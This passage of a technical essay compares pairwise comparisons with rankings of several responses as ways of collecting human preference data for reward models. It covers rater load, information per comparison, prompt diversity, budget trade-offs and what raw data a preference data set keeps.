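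Asking for a prediction as well as a vote adds to the load, and the number of comparisons is again a poor guide to how useful the prediction is. With four items, naming a favourite takes three comparisons and ranking them takes up to five. If predictions take as many comparisons as votes, ranking the items and predicting the most popular one has a load of 8, as does naming a favourite and predicting the full ranking. With the Borda count, the first format reached a tau of 0.31 and the second reached 0.61.

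Predictions help only when there is a correct answer for the better-informed raters to know. If people want different things, an answer's being surprisingly popular is no reason to think it right.

### What remains unmeasured for long responses

None of these studies asked people to rank long responses from a language model, and results for pictures and short videos may not carry over to text that takes a minute to read. The most useful missing measurements are:

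- how long the same raters take to judge a pair, find the best of four and rank four or five responses
- how often raters reread responses during a ranking, and whether this increases with the number of responses
- how often raters make mistakes on the same pair when they see it alone, in a chain and in a ranking
- whether asking for the worst response as well as the best takes as little extra time as the reading model predicts
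- whether accuracy over a session depends more on the number of comparisons or on the amount of text.

An organiser can measure some of this in a pilot study modelled on *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), in which each worker answered five questions in each of two formats and then rated how difficult and expressive each format was. Timing the answers would also give the ratio used in the break-even rule.

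If answer times vary as much as they did for full rankings in the magazine study, about 115 independent answers are enough to estimate the average time with a standard error of 10%. Comparing error rates takes more answers. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 4% one at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 1,100 answers in each format that can be marked right or wrong.

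## Choosing the query size for reward-model data

A reward model has to score responses to prompts that no rater has seen, so the developer rarely needs the exact order of the responses to any one prompt in the data. A few mistakes about one prompt do little harm if the model learns the right pattern from thousands of others. The number of different prompts therefore matters alongside raters' cognitive load, the number of queries and the total number of comparisons.

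The responses also change, because training alters the language model that writes them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on a new model's responses. Meta therefore collected preferences in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the responses. A developer who spends the whole budget in the first week can't pay raters to judge later models' responses.

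To test a reward model on new prompts, the developer has to keep every pair from the test prompts out of training. If pairs from one ranking end up in both the training and test data, the model has already seen some of the test responses. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes dividing 4,000 prompts into training, validation and test sets before any model writes a response, which prevents this overlap.

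### Formats that developers have used

OpenAI collected rankings to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters from a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which sped up the collection of comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 pairs if every prompt had four responses and 1.2 million if every prompt had nine.

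Meta chose single pairs for Llama 2, mainly to get a greater variety of prompts. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) explains that raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected over a million comparisons this way. If each comparison had its own prompt, Meta covered about 30 times as many prompts as OpenAI, and its number of pairs was similar to OpenAI's upper figure.

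Arena also uses pairs. These suit its users, who cast fewer than three votes each on average in the data that Aiyer and Shao cite.

Developers have disclosed less about recent commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their publications, found that Anthropic released about 160,000 pairs in 2022 but gave no figure for the human feedback it collected later. Open data sets are therefore a better source on current formats. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its data set, Community Alignment, with Anthropic's and with PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations with many language models.

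| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, as published | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Raters for Community Alignment chose the best of four responses, and the data set appears to count each choice as one comparison. The median rater had 26 conversations of two to four rounds each, or 52 to 104 choices. The count of 67 comparisons falls within that range but is too low to be a count of pairs. By the definition used so far, each choice takes three comparisons. Each choice also implies three pairs, because the winner beats each of the other responses, so the full data set implies about 700,000 pairs.

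Rankings are also still used. The 4,000 prompts mentioned above each have five responses, from models chosen to differ in strength. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, analyses rankings in three ways, including one that uses only the top choice and another that uses the whole order.

### Why 36 pairs from one prompt are worth less than 36 prompts

A ranking seems efficient because it gives the order of more pairs than the rater compared directly. The last column of this table shows how many separate pairwise comparisons would provide as much information as the ranking.

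| Responses ranked | Comparisons, at most | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 19 | 36 | 12.3 |

Ranking nine responses yields more pairs per comparison than ranking four (1.9 against 1.2), but the eight pairs of neighbours in a ranking of nine already determine the other 28. The last column comes from the earlier formula for Fisher information, which assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the responses are nearly equal. By this measure, the 36 pairs carry only about as much information as 12 separate pairs, fewer than the 19 comparisons the rater made.

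Pairs from one ranking also share errors. If a rater overlooks a mistake in one of nine responses and wrongly ranks that response first, as many as eight of the 36 pairs can be wrong. If each pair came from a separate prompt, the same oversight would affect only one.

Drawing many pairs from a single prompt also loses information, because the responses cover a narrow range of content. Suppose a reward model adds up weighted features of a response, such as its accuracy, its length and whether its code runs. A comparison gives information only about features on which the two responses differ, so ranking nine soup recipes reveals nothing about how raters value working code. Nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs, but these have at most eight independent differences, while 36 pairs from separate prompts can have 36.

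Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. Their standard correction uses a number ρ between 0 and 1, which here is the share of the variation in single-pair results that comes from differences between prompts. If a ranking would otherwise be worth v separate pairs, its value falls to

$$\frac{v}{1+(v-1)\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.1, a ranking of nine is worth 5.8 pairs from separate prompts instead of 12.3, and a ranking of four is worth 3.0 instead of 3.8. At that value of ρ, no query about a single prompt can be worth more than ten pairs (1/ρ). The formula is exact for estimating an average, such as how much raters value brevity across all prompts, but it is only a rough guide for a whole reward model.

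OpenAI's researchers saw the effect when they shuffled all the pairs into one data set and trained a reward model on it. The model overfitted in a single pass, learning details of the training responses that didn't carry over to new ones. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass presents it eight times. The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one training example. This improved accuracy on held-out data and saved computation, because the model scores each response only once.

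They also divided each prompt's total penalty by its number of pairs. Without this, prompts with more responses would dominate the training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. However, weighting prompts equally undervalues long rankings if the prompts are much alike. A ranking of nine responses holds 3.2 times as much information as a ranking of four when ρ is 0, but only 1.4 times as much when ρ is 0.3, so equal weights are closer to the best choice at 0.3.

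### Fitting a ranking whole or as pairs

A developer with rankings can fit each one as a whole or split it into pairs. Let $r_1$ be the reward model's score for the response that the rater put first, $r_2$ the score for the second, and so on. The penalties for a ranking of K responses are then

$$L_{\text{whole}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r_k-r_j}, \qquad L_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{j<k}\log\left(1+e^{r_k-r_j}\right).$$

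One loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking. The other is the sum of the Bradley–Terry penalties for all the pairs, which OpenAI also used but divided by the number of pairs.

The second formula treats the pairs as independent, although they aren't. Suppose three responses have equal scores. Plackett–Luce gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6. Treating the three pairs as independent gives each order a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the six orders total 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of the two possible loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot contain.

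In the setting that Zhu and colleagues analyse, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, both methods nevertheless recover the true reward. Their guarantee concerns the error in the predicted difference between two responses, averaged over the pairs in the data by taking the root mean square. For split pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

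where C is a constant and γ gets smaller as the range of possible rewards grows. The number n counts ranked prompts, not pairs. Four times as many prompts therefore halve the limit, whereas going from 6 pairs per prompt to 36 leaves it unchanged. The true error can still fall when the rankings get longer, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

The proven limit on error is about K² times larger for fitting whole rankings, but Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from their proof rather than the method. With large samples, fitting whole rankings has the smaller variance. They also simulated rankings of four and nine responses, with three features and up to 500 samples. Both methods converged, but fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors as the samples grew, and the gap was wider for nine responses than for four.

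Splitting rankings into pairs loses a modest amount of information. For nearly equal responses, the information formula implies that split pairs keep 94% of the information in a ranking of four and 88% in a ranking of nine. A developer who already has software for pairs could make up the difference by collecting 7% more rankings of four or 14% more rankings of nine.

The guarantee covers only pairs like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which the developer always picks the one with the highest estimated reward, and the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for any number of comparisons. This can happen when a response appears so rarely that its estimated reward is mostly a guess, which is sometimes too high. They propose subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, which lowers the estimates for responses unlike those in the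 data. More varied prompts and responses reduce the need for this margin.

### Tests of query size in reward learning

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compared ranking all the recordings in a query with choosing only the best one, in simulation. A program judged short recordings of a car on a highway or a spacecraft landing on the moon in place of a human rater. It answered 25 queries with either three or five recordings each, and the researchers repeated each test eight times. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones.

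Ranking the recordings in a query did significantly better than choosing only the best one when the number of recordings per query was the same. Part of this advantage comes from extra work, since ranking five recordings takes up to seven comparisons and choosing the best takes four. But ranking three recordings did as well as choosing the best of five, even though the rater makes only three comparisons and watches two fewer recordings. This supports the earlier finding that choosing only the best discards much of what the rater has worked out. The simulated rater never tired, so the test cannot show whether people would rank as carefully as they choose.

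The later SeqRank and LiRE studies, described above, instead gave every method the same number of comparisons. This is fairer to single pairs, and both studies still found gains from reusing items.

In a newer test, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*) had a vision-language model, instead of human raters, rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They fitted the rankings both whole and split into pairs, and also tested two methods that used single pairs. One of the best results with whole rankings was an average success rate of 86%. In two of the three tasks, one of the two ranking methods had the highest average.

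The results from Katkuri and colleagues are weak evidence for any particular ranking size. They tried three sizes and emphasise that at least one did well in each task, so rankings had more chances to succeed than single pairs. Unlike a person, their rater can also rank five images in one request without getting tired.

The evidence on splitting rankings into pairs is mixed. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh proved an advantage for longer rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, but got better results in practice by splitting them into pairs. LiRE also did better with pairs. The theoretical advantage of whole rankings depends on raters following the model throughout the list, and someone who chooses the best response carefully may order the worst ones almost at random.

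### More responses or more varied ones

A larger query doesn't help if all the responses are alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models to the same prompts. They looked at two dimensions of values, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. People varied widely, but the models' English responses matched only 41% of their preferences.

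When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. With nine independent responses, the figure would be at most 31%, and the rater would have more than twice as much to read. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values, which raised the figure to 60% without enlarging the query.

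They then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on independently written responses beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained on the varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test shows that the varied sets made the preferences learnable, but not that people would notice the same improvement.

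Variety reduces precision because easy comparisons add little information. Five responses from models of very different strength are quick to rank but provide fewer close comparisons than five from models of similar strength. The most useful sets contain responses that differ in content but are similar in overall quality.

### One budget of 1,000 hours, spent three ways

Suppose a developer hires 200 raters for five hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. At the rates Zhang and colleagues paid, $28 to $90 an hour, this costs $28,000 to $90,000. As in the earlier example, raters take 60 seconds to read a long response and 10 seconds to make each decision, and they remember what they read.

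| Plan | Time per query | Different prompts | Queries per rater | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 130 s | 27,692 | about 138 | 27,692 |
| One ranking of four per prompt | 290 s | 12,413 | about 62 | 74,478 |
| One pair per prompt, judged twice by each of 20 raters | 130 s | 692 | about 138 | 692, with 40 answers each |

The first plan is best for a general assistant that handles many kinds of request, if prompts are cheap and raters mostly share standards. It also puts less cognitive load on raters than ranking does. Over five hours, each rater makes about 138 comparisons, while ranking 62 sets of four can take 310 comparisons.

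Whether rankings improve a reward model more than pairs do depends on how much prompts differ. This table applies the formula with ρ to the same 1,000 hours and expresses each plan's value as an equivalent number of separate pairs. It includes rankings of nine, which take 730 seconds each.

| Query | Prompts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 27,692 | 27,700 | 27,700 | 27,700 |
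| Ranking of four | 12,413 | 47,600 | 37,100 | 25,700 |
| Ranking of nine | 4,931 | 60,900 | 28,500 | 13,800 |

Rankings of nine do best if prompts make no difference, but they do worse than single pairs once ρ exceeds about 0.11. Rankings of four do better than single pairs until ρ reaches about 0.25, so they are less risky than rankings of nine for a developer who doesn't know ρ. If raters also spend a minute writing or reading each prompt, the threshold for rankings of four rises to about 0.38, because a ranking of four spreads that minute over more comparisons than a single pair does.

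This result depends on raters remembering the responses they have read. If they reread both responses before every decision, a ranking of four takes 650 seconds, and 1,000 hours of rankings are equivalent to at most 21,200 separate pairs. Collecting single pairs is then better for any value of ρ.

Rankings are also useful when prompts are scarce. Suppose a hospital can supply only 2,000 real questions from its doctors. Comparing one pair of responses to each question takes 72 hours. Ranking nine responses to each takes 406 hours, so the developer would have time for two people to rank each set.

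The third plan tests whether raters want different things. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if everyone shared one order and answered correctly 84% of the time, or if 84% of raters firmly preferred one response and 16% firmly preferred the other. Telling these cases apart takes two answers from each person, as explained earlier.

With 20 raters, the measure of persistent disagreement described earlier is still rough for a single prompt, with a standard error of about 0.2. Averaging over 50 prompts on the same topic reduces this to about 0.03, if errors on different prompts are independent. The plan can therefore show that raters disagree persistently about a topic such as medical advice, but it can't establish how they divide on each question. The same applies to the prompts in Community Alignment that ten people judged, since a share near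 one half has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points when it is estimated from ten answers.

Two answers per person may still be too few to find the response with the higher average utility. The earlier example needed eleven answers per person, and if 20 raters each give eleven, 1,000 hours are enough for only 125 prompts. Raters may also remember their first answers, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

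The third plan's 692 prompts are only 2.5% as many as the first plan's, so they make a poor training set for a general reward model. Many developers could combine the two plans. Spending 800 hours on single pairs and 200 on repeated ones gives 22,153 prompts for training and another 138 for studying disagreement. If disagreement is small, the developer can pool all the answers with more confidence. If it is large on some topics, the developer can assign more raters to those topics in the next round or train separate reward models for different groups.

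### What the data set must record

The developer can check the choice of query size later only if the data set keeps the raters' raw answers. A file that lists only preferred and rejected responses looks the same whether the pairs came from separate prompts, a chain or a ranking.

| Record | What it lets the developer check |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Whether people disagree persistently, and whether each inference uses only one person's answers |
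| The prompt and every response shown, with the model that wrote it | Whether test prompts are new, and how varied the responses were |
| The order on the screen and the order of comparisons | Whether position affected the answers, and how to weight answers from chains |
| Every direct answer, including ties and skipped questions | Which pairs the rater judged and which the developer inferred |
| The time of each answer and the session | Whether raters slowed down, rushed or became less consistent |

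A random rater code can link answers to raters without revealing anyone's name. Zhang and colleagues list Anthropic's 2022 data as lacking this link, so nobody can use that data set to check whether the same people kept disagreeing.

Marking inferred pairs matters because they repeat the rater's mistakes. A rater sorting four responses may make five comparisons, with the sixth inferred from those. If inferred pairs are marked, the developer can train one reward model with them and another without them, then compare the two models on new prompts. The developer can also ask the same rater to compare some inferred pairs directly and count how often the answers agree with the inferences.

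The order of responses on the screen should be random and recorded, because a fixed order hides the effect of position. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, describes evaluations that showed two or four responses in random order.

Answer times can also improve the reward model, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to predict larger reward differences for the faster ones. It compares times only within similar groups, such as answers from one rater, because a fast answer may reflect quick reading rather than a strong preference. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a standard Bradley–Terry fit to reach the same performance. The answer times were also simulated, so the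 saving could be smaller when people read long responses.

A complete ranking can also be converted to a simpler format later. *PRISM-X* could reduce each ranking to its top choice, but no one can recover a full ranking from the top choice alone. A developer who is unsure which format will work best can therefore collect a few hundred rankings of four, record and time every step, and train separate reward models on the top choices, the direct comparisons and the full rankings. Testing all three models on the same new prompts shows how much each extra answer contributed, and the recorded times show how long raters spent on it.
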